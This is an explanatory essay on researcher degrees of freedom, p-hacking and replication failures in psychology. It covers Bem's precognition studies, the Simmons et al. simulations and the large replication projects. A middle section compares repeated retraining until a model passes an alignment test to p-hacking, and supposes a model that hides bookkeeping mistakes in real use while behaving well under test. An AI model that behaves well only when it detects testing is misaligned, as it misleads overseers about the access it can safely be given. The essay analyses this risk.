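# Researcher degrees of freedom and the replication crisis as a model of false reassurance in alignment testing

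## What are researcher degrees of freedom, and what do they have to do with testing AI?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that scientists leave open when they begin a study. Someone who makes those choices after seeing some of the data can reach a convincing but false result, often without meaning to. Psychologists began to take the problem seriously around 2011, partly because of a set of experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events.

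Daryl Bem of Cornell University was one of the world's best-known social psychologists when he reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011). In the first, 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, the students had picked the right curtain 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the other pictures, they scored 49.8%. In a later experiment, students recalled words from a list and then practised some of the words. They had recalled the words they would later practise better than the others. Eight of the nine experiments produced statistically significant results by the usual standard.

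Most readers did not believe Bem's paper, but they had trouble saying which rule he had broken. Lee Ross, a Stanford psychologist and close friend of Bem's who reviewed the paper for the journal, did not believe in precognition either. But he told the journalist Daniel Engber, for *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real* (2017), that the paper deserved acceptance by the field's normal rules. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to any suggestion that the work was good, and in *Daryl Bem and Arthur Conan Doyle* (2017) he ranked it with several notoriously bad papers of the period. These judgements are closer than they sound, since the papers on Gelman's list had also passed peer review.

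According to Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology’s Renaissance*, Bem's article made psychologists wonder how a respected and well-meaning scientist could amass so much evidence for an obviously false claim. Together with a fraud scandal and a failure to repeat one of social psychology's most famous experiments, it helped start what people now call the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not reappear when other researchers repeat the work. (Nelson and colleagues dislike the name. In their view the real crisis was the preceding decades, when nobody had noticed.)

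### The statistics in brief

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. In Bem's first experiment, the null hypothesis was that students would guess right half the time. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. Bem's 100 sessions contained 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, so chance alone would produce about 780 correct guesses. The students made about 48 more than that. The p-value was .01, which means that if precognition doesn't exist, about one such experiment in a hundred would give a result at least this strong.

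Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it isn't the chance that this assumption is true. A reader who thinks precognition is nearly impossible can accept Bem's p-value of .01 and still think that luck or a flaw in the study is a more likely explanation.

A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. With the threshold at .05, about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect will produce one, even if the researcher is honest. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) probably found one when they repeated Bem's first experiment on a huge scale in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*. In their second study, which had 127,000 trials and a protocol fixed in advance, people guessed right slightly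 less often than chance would predict (49.65%, p = .013). In their third study, which had 217,800 trials, people guessed right 50.07% of the time, and the effect was gone. The researchers think an artefact of method, such as a false positive, is the more plausible explanation, but they leave open a stranger one.

The opposite mistake is a false negative, where a study misses an effect that exists. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) point out that samples of 20 are too small to reliably detect even that men are heavier than women on average. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Bem reported that his design, with 100 participants, had a power of .80 for an effect of the size typical in earlier work on precognition, so about one experiment in five should have missed the effect even if it were real.

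If precognition does not exist and each of Bem's nine experiments was a single planned test at the .05 level, the chance of eight or more significant results was about one in three billion, so luck alone can't plausibly explain the eight he reported. Ulrich Schimmack makes the same argument in *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected*, although he counts nine successes, and he concludes that something in the procedure favoured significant results. He also recounts that the journal's editor declined a request to retract Bem's paper because the practices in question were widespread in social psychology and did not then count as clear violations.

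In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that a study leaves open. Their example is the choice of which reaction times to discard. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that researchers set the cut-off for "too fast" at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and the cut-off for "too slow" anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher who hopes for a significant result can choose whichever one produces it and feel justified.

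Bem's first experiment left plenty of room for such choices. E.J. Wagenmakers, a methodologist at the University of Amsterdam, noticed that Bem could have looked for precognition of neutral pictures, or happy ones, or romantic ones. Bem's paper reports scores of 49.6% for neutral pictures, 49.4% for positive, 50.2% for romantic and 51.3% for negative. If the negative pictures had scored 53%, it would have been easy to write a paper about sensing danger. Bem reported alternative versions of some analyses to answer this kind of suspicion, and his wording implies that he had settled on the erotic pictures beforehand, but readers had no way to check that he had.

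P-hacking is trying several analyses or stopping rules and reporting one that gives a significant result. Simmons and colleagues did this on purpose to show how easy it is. They had 20 students listen either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of .040. The participants were real and the statistical method was legitimate, but the experimenters left out many other things they could have reported. Their simulations showed how quickly such choices raise the chance of a false positive.

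Publication bias means that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Suppose twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist. One gets a significant result and publishes it, and the other nineteen put their results in a file drawer. Psychologists worried for decades about those unpublished studies, but Nelson and colleagues think they should have worried more about unpublished analyses. They argue that a researcher whose first analysis fails seldom gives up on the study, and will try again without the outliers, or within a subset of participants, until something works. On this account, the drawers hold some failed studies and a great many failed analyses of studies that were published. That would explain the old puzzle of how a field whose samples were mostly too small to detect anything reliably could report success nearly every time. The argument is partly an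 inference about how people behave, but Nelson and colleagues admitted to having had these habits themselves.

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the same result appears again. Bem's results mostly did not. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) ran one of his word-recall experiments three times, with 150 participants in all, and found no evidence of the effect (p = .83). FORRT's *Feeling the future*, the page for Bem's paper in a public atlas of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one had a mixed result. Bem replied to his critics by pooling 90 studies, which he interpreted as support for his findings. Walleczek and colleagues give such pooled evidence little weight as long as the underlying studies lack safeguards against bias.

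Two of those safeguards recur throughout the literature. One is preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. On AsPredicted, a preregistration website that Simmons and colleagues launched, researchers answer eight questions, including how many observations they will collect and how they will treat outliers. If a sceptic later doubts that the researchers planned to adjust for father's age, the researchers can point to the form.

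In a Registered Report, a journal reviews an article and accepts it in principle before anyone knows the results, so it cannot reject the article for a disappointing outcome. A parapsychology journal used an early prototype of the format in the 1970s. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) ran a new version of Bem's first experiment as a Registered Report, using a design that 15 believers in his interpretation and 14 doubters had agreed on. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

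### Testing a model until it passes

An AI developer can end up in a similar position when checking whether a trained model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the developer did not intend. Any such check is an alignment test. For instance, the developer might give the model a bookkeeping job in a simulated company where hiding a mistake would earn a better rating, and count how often the model hides it.

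Say the model hides the mistake in 30 runs out of 100. The developer changes the training recipe (the data, objectives and procedure that produce the model), perhaps by adding examples of honest bookkeeping, then trains a new version and tests it. It fails again, less badly. The developer drops some of the data, adjusts the objective, and trains a third version and a fourth, which also fail. The fifth passes, and the developer reports that the model has passed its alignment test. This is true, but a reader who hears only about the pass will assume the developer trained one model and tested it once.

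Bem described his own work similarly. He told Engber that he would start an experiment, abandon it if it was going nowhere, and restart it with changes. "I didn't keep very close track of which ones I had discarded," he said. An AI developer may well keep better records, but they help outsiders only if someone publishes them.

None of this has to be dishonest. Engineers find faults, fix them and test again, and a developer who released the first version would deserve more blame than one who released the fifth. But the test gives the same result whether the new recipe removed the unwanted goal or left it in place and changed only what the model does in situations that resemble the test. In the second case, the model might no longer hide mistakes in simulated companies but still hide them in a real one, or its behaviour might depend on signs that a situation is artificial.

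This matters because the developer runs the test to predict what the model will do elsewhere. Simulating a company lets the developer do this without putting real accounts at risk. If the model passes, people use that result to decide which files it may open, how much money it may move and how closely to check its work. A model that behaves well only under test would get that access and then behave badly where it can do real damage. In one respect it is worse than a model that plainly fails, because a plain failure keeps people careful. False reassurance here means a clean result that raises confidence more than the procedure behind it justifies.

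The parallel with research runs as follows.

| | In a scientific study | In alignment testing |
|---|---|---|
| What is up for judgement | A hypothesis | A model |
| How someone judges it | An analysis | A test |
| The outcome they hope for | A significant result | A pass |
| What readers rarely see | The file drawer | Discarded training runs |

The table leaves out one large difference, which is that scientists usually want to find an effect, while a developer who tests for misalignment wants to find nothing. If the null hypothesis is that the model has no unwanted goals, a pass is a null result, and the main error to worry about is a false negative. Statistical power therefore matters much more here than in Bem's case. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in one run out of a hundred. A test of 20 independent runs will turn up no misbehaviour about 82% of the time, even without p-hacking.

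There is also a difference in the developer's favour. Trying a tenth analysis doesn't change whether precognition exists, but trying a tenth training recipe produces a different model, which may actually be better.

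## How does undisclosed flexibility turn noise into a clean result?

Each extra analysis makes a researcher more likely to have something to report, even when there is no real effect. In the simplest case, one line of arithmetic gives the size of the increase.

Suppose an effect doesn't exist and a researcher tests for it once, with the threshold at .05. She has a 95% chance of a non-significant result, which is the right answer. If she runs another, unrelated test, the chance that both give the right answer is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. That leaves a chance of nearly 10% that she gets at least one false positive. In general, if α is the threshold and k is the number of independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

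1 − (1 − α)^k

If there is no real effect and α is .05, a researcher who runs 5 independent tests has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result. The chance rises to 51% with 14 tests and 64% with 20.

Tests are independent if the result of one carries no information about the others, which is rarely true of tests on the same people. For example, a researcher might measure how much participants like a product and how much they would pay for it. If chance puts several enthusiastic people in one group, both measures will rise in that group.

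Correlation of this kind bunches false positives into fewer studies without reducing their number. In 1,000 studies of effects that don't exist, with two tests in each, about 100 of the 2,000 tests will give false positives whether or not the tests are correlated. If the tests are independent, the false positives will be spread over 97 or 98 studies. If the two measures are the same measure under two names, the false positives will come in pairs, and only about 50 studies will have any. Most real pairs of measures fall between these two cases.

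Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a researcher who tries up to ten outcome measures and reports whichever gives a significant result. She got a false positive about 40% of the time with uncorrelated measures, as the formula predicts, and less often with correlated ones. Larger samples didn't help, because each test has a 5% false-positive rate at any sample size.

### Four ordinary choices

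Simmons and colleagues used simulations to find out what everyday flexibility does to the error rate. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no effect in them, then analysed each one as a flexible researcher might. The basic design was an experiment with two groups of 20 people. They gave the researcher four kinds of choice:

- She has two outcome measures, with a correlation of .5, and can report either one or their average.
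- She tests after 20 people per group. If the result isn't significant, she adds ten more per group and tests again.
- She can control for gender, or look for a treatment that works differently in men and women. (The simulation assigned gender by the equivalent of a coin toss, so it couldn't matter.)
- She runs three groups, such as a low, medium and high dose, and can report any two of them or the trend across all three.

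The table gives the share of samples in which at least one analysis was significant. Without flexibility, the figures would be 5% and 1%.

| What the researcher left open | p < .05 | p < .01 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Use of gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Which groups to report | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
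| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice alone adds about 3 to 8 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Adding those increases together would give a rate of about 27% for all four choices. The actual rate is more than twice that because each outcome measure can be combined with each sample size, each use of gender and each selection of groups, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 possible analyses. These analyses overlap heavily, so the rate is about what 18 independent tests would produce. With 72 independent tests, a false positive would be almost certain.

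### What the Beatles experiment left out

Simmons and colleagues used the same kind of flexibility with real participants in their Beatles experiment. They reported the experiment twice in the same paper, once as a journal would normally have published it and once with all the omitted details restored.

The short version mentions 20 students and two songs. The experiment had 34 students, and some of them heard a third song, the Wiggles' children's song "Hot Potato", which had made students in a companion experiment say they felt older. The researchers left those students out. Besides birth dates, the short version mentions only a question about the students' fathers' ages. The researchers had also asked about their mothers' ages, their gender and politics, how old they felt, whether they would enjoy eating at a diner, the square root of 100, and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won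 an award. They could have used any of these answers as an outcome or a control variable if it had helped.

Without adjusting for father's age, the Beatles listeners were 20.3 years old on average and the others 21.2, a difference well within the range of chance (p = .33). The adjustment widened the gap to 20.1 against 21.5 and brought the p-value down to .040. The researchers had also been checking the results after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. The short version left out the awkward result that the Beatles listeners felt older than the others, though not significantly so.

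The short version met the reporting standards of the time. Simmons and colleagues thought the full version would be "all but impossible to publish".

### Why it matters when you stop

Choosing when to stop collecting data can noticeably increase false positives, even though it looks like the most innocent of the four choices because more data is normally better. Simmons et al. found that many of their colleagues thought the effect was trivial. We can see why those colleagues were wrong by following 1,000 hypothetical researchers who each study an effect that doesn't exist.

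All 1,000 of them test after 20 participants per group. About 50 get a significant result by luck, so they stop and write it up. The other 950 add ten people per group and test again. The simulated false-positive rate was 7.7%, or 77 in 1,000, so about 27 of the 950 must get a significant result on the second test.

Now suppose that all 1,000 had waited until they had 30 people per group and tested once. About 50 would have had a significant result, but they wouldn't have been the same 50 who succeeded early. Some of those early results would have lost significance as new participants were added, but under optional stopping, those researchers never recruit the new participants. Because a study ends early only when its result is significant, all the extra errors are false positives.

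More frequent checks make this worse. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after each new person per group, up to 50. She got a false positive 22% of the time. If she checked only after every 20 new people per group, the rate was 12.7%. (Her 41 checks would give a rate of 88% if they were independent, but each check reuses nearly all the data from the one before.)

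Investigators in a medical trial can check the data early without raising the false-positive rate if they plan the looks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each one. Simmons and colleagues rejected a similar correction for researcher degrees of freedom in general, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding.

### How a single analysis can go wrong

So far the researcher has run several analyses and hidden some of them. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that noise can also produce a clean result when she runs only one.

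A reader's comment under Gelman's blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* gives the example of a drug trial that compares three doses and also records each patient's sex. The researchers hadn't planned to compare men with women, but they notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and they test that difference. They run only one test, but they picked a pair that stood out from the 15 possible pairs among six groups. If they always pick the pair with the strongest result, their single test will be significant whenever any of the 15 would have been, so their false-positive rate is the same as if they had run all 15.

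The p-value can't account for this, because it describes what would happen in other data sets if there were no effect, and is only correct if the researcher would have run the same test on them. Gelman and Loken write the problem as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, φ stands for all the choices about how to analyse it, and T is the test. The p-value is valid if the researcher fixes φ in advance, but not if φ depends on y, even if she calculates T only once. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually calculate T once with a φ that depends on y. When critics point this out, the researchers think they are being accused of running many tests, and truthfully deny it.

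One of their published examples is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts. They surveyed 100 online volunteers and 24 college students. Their theory was that shades of red signal sexual interest.

Beall and Tracy counted red and pink shirts together, but a pattern in only one of the colors would also have fitted the theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy found the pattern in both of their samples, but they could have explained a pattern in just one. If it had appeared only among the students, for example, they could have said that older women, many of them married,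 had less need to attract men.

Three options for colour, two for the fertile days, two for the comparison days and three for the samples make 36 analyses. That count leaves out the rules about whom to include, which were loose enough that 9 of the 24 students were in the data despite failing one of them. Each added decision multiplies the count, and *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) gets 3,072 ways to run the analysis from nine decisions in one published study.

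Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but don't think it helps, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. They guess that repeating the study with a fixed protocol would have about a 5% chance of producing a significant result, the same as if there were no effect.

They acknowledge that their argument is awkward because it criticises researchers for what they would have done with data that nobody collected. Nobody can prove such a claim about a particular study, and the size of the problem depends on how the researchers made their choice. If Beall and Tracy had picked the fertile days by looking only at the cycle dates, without seeing the shirt colours, the choice would have done no harm, even though it depended on the data. If they had picked whichever days gave the clearest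 result, it would have been as bad as trying all the options. A published paper seldom gives readers enough information to tell which happened, and the researchers themselves may not know.

This is why honesty isn't much protection. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, the published version of their paper, Gelman and Loken praise Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl for a study of political extremism. The three psychologists had found that extremists were more inclined to see images as black or white than as shades of grey. The effect was large and statistically significant, but they held off publishing it and collected a large new sample with every decision fixed beforehand. They had a 99% chance of another significant result if their first estimate was right, but the new p-value was .59.

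Most researchers in their position would have published the first result in good faith. Gelman and Loken suspect that good faith makes things worse, because people who know they haven't cheated are more willing to believe a significant result. The same would hold for an AI developer reporting a passed alignment test, and outsiders can learn little from her sincerity about how much the pass is worth.

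The researcher usually can't correct the p-value afterwards by counting the analyses she might have run, because she doesn't notice most of the choices she makes. The drug trial is an exception, since it has 15 known pairs, and a threshold of about .0034 for each would bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. But Beall and Tracy had no reason to wonder what they would have done if the effect had appeared for grey shirts instead. Outsiders also struggle to identify the choices that matter. When many teams analysed the same data in one experiment, the choices that its organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026).

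### Does it take a lot of p-hacking?

Schimmack (2021) argues in *False False Positive Psychology* that the simulations behind the famous 61% figure contradict the lesson many psychologists drew from it, that a little p-hacking can make anything significant. No single choice raised the false-positive rate above 12.6%. To reach 61%, a researcher has to use all four in every study, and even then about two studies in five produce no significant result. Schimmack regards using all four this way as fraud that the profession tolerates.

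Schimmack also simulated the Beatles experiment, with its three groups, two outcome measures and ten control variables. His imaginary researcher started with 10 people per group and kept adding three more until she had a significant result or passed 200 per group. She found a significant result 77% of the time. But the real experiments were tiny, and Schimmack puts the chance of success at that size at about 40%, or 16% for two experiments in a row. So he thinks Simmons and colleagues were lucky, used even more flexibility than they disclosed, or had failed experiments they didn't mention.

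Schimmack had to guess several details of the design, and he says that the 2011 paper didn't simulate optional stopping, although it did so at some length. His main point still holds, though. Flexibility in one or two choices makes false positives two or three times as common as they should be, but it doesn't let researchers produce them at will.

How reassuring that is depends on whether studies that find nothing get published. At a rate of 12.6%, a laboratory that studies only non-existent effects will get a false positive in about one of every eight studies, and it can leave the other seven unpublished. Schimmack would agree, since he complains that Simmons and colleagues paid too little attention to publication bias. His distinction between a little p-hacking and a lot is also less clear than it looks. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulation with ten outcome measures, a single kind of flexibility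 produced a false-positive rate of 40%. And if Gelman and Loken are right, a researcher can search through dozens of analyses by eye without thinking of it as p-hacking.

The 61% is the chance of a false positive when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four kinds of flexibility. Schimmack is most persuasive when he distinguishes this from the share of published findings that are false, which also depends on how often researchers study real effects. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined p-values across the sciences and concluded, in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, that p-hacking was widespread but that its effect was probably weak relative to the real effects being measured. This gives Schimmack some support, although a distortion that is mild on average can still ruin an individual study.

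Schimmack advises readers to ignore results with p-values above .01. In his simulation, only 500 of the 7,718 false positives fell below that level. This advice is useful for reading old papers, but those 500 came from 10,000 simulated studies, so the false-positive rate was still 5% when it should have been 1%. The .01 cutoff would work less well as a new rule for journals, because researchers would know about it and keep trying until they got below it. With all four kinds of flexibility, they would succeed 21.5% of the time.

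### Does the search spoil the test?

Mark Rubin of Durham University has a more basic objection. He accepts that researchers p-hack and that this can mislead people, but he denies that it usually raises the false-positive rate of the hypothesis they report. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) he imagines a researcher who compares men's and women's self-esteem and gets a p-value of .061. She removes one outlier, gets .032 and reports only that. By the usual reckoning, she has had two chances to go wrong, so her error rate is 9.8%. (This is the figure for independent tests. Hers share all but one of their 328 participants, so the true figure is barely above 5%.)

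Rubin says that this is the error rate for a claim she never made, that at least one of the two tests shows a difference. Her actual claim concerns the data without the outlier. In a long run of studies that always remove outliers in the same way, that claim would be wrong 5% of the time if there were no difference. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) he says the same about the Beatles experiment, where the relevant long run consists of studies that always adjust for father's age. He also applies this argument to forking paths, saying that a researcher who took the left fork made a claim about the left fork, so the right one is irrelevant.

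The arithmetic is correct. If someone repeated the Beatles experiment with a fixed sample size and the adjustment for father's age settled in advance, they would have a 5% chance of a false positive. But journal readers see this test because it came out significant, so it isn't a random selection from such tests. Rubin quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who argues that if a search often turns up impressive results by chance alone, finding one gives little assurance that it wasn't due to chance this time.

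Rubin answers her with an analogy. If a laboratory tests 20 athletes for drugs and announces only the one positive result, the other 19 tests don't make that result any less accurate. He is right about the athletes, because each test answers a question about a different person. The same is true of some research. If someone compares men's and women's attitudes to 20 unrelated subjects, finding no difference on the death penalty doesn't weaken a finding about ice cream.

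P-hacking is usually more like testing one athlete 20 times and announcing the one positive. The 19 negative results are evidence about the same athlete, so hiding them is misleading. Rubin himself says that the analyses with and without the outlier can bear on the same underlying claim about men and women. If the researcher gets that claim wrong, Rubin calls it a theoretical error rather than a statistical one, and he agrees that selective reporting makes such errors more likely. So the dispute is largely about what to call the mistake, and either way it misleads a reader who wants to know whether a song can make people younger.

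A researcher can follow Rubin in ignoring the paths not taken and still get a p-value that allows for the search. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) describes how to calculate how unusual her result is among only the data sets that would have led her to the same choice. In the simplest kind of selection, she runs one planned test and reports it only if the p-value is below .05. If there is no effect, the p-values she reports will be spread evenly between 0 and .05, and four-fifths of them will be .04 or lower. So a reported p-value of .040, the same as in the Beatles experiment, becomes .80 after adjusting for the selection.

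## How much has it distorted published research?

Simmons and colleagues showed how badly flexibility could distort a field if everyone used it freely. The actual distortion is harder to measure because a published p-hacked result looks like any other. Researchers have tried to measure it by repeating published studies, giving old data to new analysts, asking scientists about their research habits, and comparing journal articles with a drug regulator's files. Each method catches some distortions and misses others.

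### Repeating the study with new data

The broadest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme to measure the credibility of social and behavioural research. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the programme, and 865 researchers took part. They sampled 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

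*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. The replication teams used the original materials when they could get them, sent their plans to outside reviewers, and preregistered them. Their samples were larger, typically 545 observations compared with 206 in the original studies.

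A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant result in the same direction as the original. By that criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Another 40.4% gave no significant result, and 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The success rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 papers were in education, and chance could easily explain differences of this size.

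The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues converted most of the results to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

"About half" depends on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old data with the new and checking whether the combined result is significant. This is generous, because every original result was positive and any bias in it carries over into the pooled data. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original estimate lies within the replication's margin of error. This is harsh, because a replication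 that finds a much bigger effect than the original also counts as a failure. A loose criterion is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a teaching method has any effect, but a school deciding whether the method is worth the money needs to know the size of the effect.

An earlier and better-known project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the average correlation fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The success rate was higher in SCORE, where 49% of the 58 psychology papers replicated. This may not show progress, because the two projects drew on different journals and years, and with samples this small the gap could be due to chance.

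The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the experience and expertise of either the original or the replicating team. Researchers whose work fails to replicate sometimes blame the replicators' lack of skill, but the collaboration found little support for this.

Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive claims, so their figures can't tell us how often a finding of "no effect" holds up.

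### Giving the same data to other analysts

A replication changes the participants, the year and often the country, so it can fail for many reasons. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) removed most of those reasons by keeping the data fixed. They picked one claim from each of 100 studies in the SCORE sample and gave each study's original data to at least five analysts, who tested the claim in whatever way they thought best.

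Other researchers had run projects like this, but usually on one or two questions at a time. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of such work in the social sciences, found only three papers, covering five hypotheses, whose effect sizes it could compare. Aczel and colleagues drew on a random sample of papers, which largely answers sceptics who could object that the organisers had picked unusually ambiguous questions to make their point.

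Of their 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. Every analyst agreed with the original on only 34 of the 100 claims. If the disagreements had been spread at random, groups of five would have unanimously agreed with the original on about 22, so the disagreements were somewhat concentrated in particular studies. Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones.

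The analysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Aczel and colleagues measured size with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original figure, and 57% came within 0.20. The other 43% differed from the original by more than 0.20, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Analysts who rated themselves as experts differed from the original as often as the others did, and large samples didn't bring the results closer to it.

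This tells us how much room the original authors had, but not what they did with it. For that, the direction of the differences is more informative. If the authors had chosen among the reasonable analyses without regard to the result, the reanalyses should have come out larger about as often as smaller. They tended to come out smaller, and the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49. (The medians, which a few huge effects can't distort, were 0.43 and 0.35.)

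Publication bias could produce that drop without any p-hacking. Suppose ten teams each choose one analysis in good faith. The teams whose analysis happens to give a strong result are more likely to be published, and anyone who reanalyses their data will probably find a weaker one. Aczel and colleagues raise another possibility, that the reanalysts leaned towards small effects, perhaps because scientists like to have something new to say.

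The 100 studies were also better documented than most, because Aczel and colleagues left out papers whose data they couldn't get or whose published numbers had failed an earlier check. Both problems are common. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in the SCORE sample. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got exactly the published result in 54% of cases and at least approximately the same result in 74%. Some of the apparent distortion in the literature may therefore be error or poor record-keeping.

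### Asking the scientists

In 2012, three behavioural scientists published an anonymous survey of questionable research practices. They had emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 replied. To encourage honesty, they promised some of the psychologists a donation to charity that would grow with the truthfulness of their answers, as judged by a scoring formula.

They also asked everyone to guess how many colleagues had used each practice and how many of those would admit it. They combined these guesses with the admissions to estimate the true share who had used each practice. The table gives the results for six of the ten practices, for the psychologists who had been promised the donation.

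| Practice | Admitted it | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 66.5% | 78% |
| Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how it changed the results | 43.4% | 62% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction | 35.0% | 54% |
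| Falsifying data | 1.7% | 9% |

Among those who finished this version of the survey, 94% admitted to at least one of the ten practices. They mostly thought what they had done was defensible, which fits Gelman and Loken's view that a researcher can go wrong without feeling dishonest.

The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected to the survey's wording. If asked whether they had ever failed to report all of a study's measures, a researcher who left out a filler question about the weather would truthfully answer yes, and so would one who tried five outcomes and hid the four that failed. Fiedler and Schwarz instead asked German psychologists about measures relevant to the finding, and got much lower estimates of how common the practices were.

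They also objected that the original question asked whether someone had ever done these things, not how often. A psychologist who peeked at her data once in twenty years gives the same answer as one who does it in every study. The 2012 paper has some evidence on frequency, from a separate survey that asked 133 people at a conference about a longer list of practices and let half of them say how often. Among the answers that admitted to a practice, 64% were "once or twice" and only 10% were "frequently".

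The survey is good evidence that these practices were normal, but we can infer little from it about how many findings they spoiled. It covers only whether researchers had ever used each practice, so we can't tell how many of them combined several kinds of flexibility in every study, as the 61% figure requires.

### Comparing the journals with the regulator's files

Publication bias is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know how many studies researchers have run. Drug trials are an exception because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials, including the outcome it planned to measure, and then submit the results even if they are unfavorable.

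In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used FDA files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in a way that made them look positive, and only three appeared as negative.

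A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared successful. The true figure in the FDA's files was 51%. The drugs did work better than a placebo in the FDA's data, but the effect looked about a third larger in the journals.

No other evidence here separates the two kinds of distortion so clearly. The 22 unpublished trials are a clear case of publication bias. The 11 that changed from negative or questionable to positive, half as many, are closer to p-hacking, since the published reports had to emphasise something other than the planned result.

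In 2022, Turner and different colleagues studied the same question for four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals had accurately reported all the positive trials and 7 of the negative ones, a much better record than in the earlier study. The exaggeration had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. By then US law required companies to register most such trials publicly, which may have helped, but 30 trials of one class of drug are too few to say how much. Both studies covered only whether the drugs worked, so they don't show whether journals had underreported the drugs' harms.

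Applying Turner's percentages to psychology would be a mistake. A drug company can lose a fortune if a trial fails, while a psychologist may lose a publication. But the company knows that a regulator has its plan and data, and until recently hardly any psychologists were in that position.

### Why low replication doesn't prove p-hacking

P-hacking is only one possible reason a finding shrinks or disappears in a replication. A worked example shows how large an effect the other causes can have without p-hacking.

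Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, the median in the SCORE replications. Many honest researchers each test it once, on 206 people, the typical size of the original studies. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant, so nobody can get a significant result without overestimating the effect. About 30% of the researchers will get one, and they will report a correlation of about 0.18 on average. If journals publish only those results, the reported correlation will fall by almost half when someone repeats the work properly.

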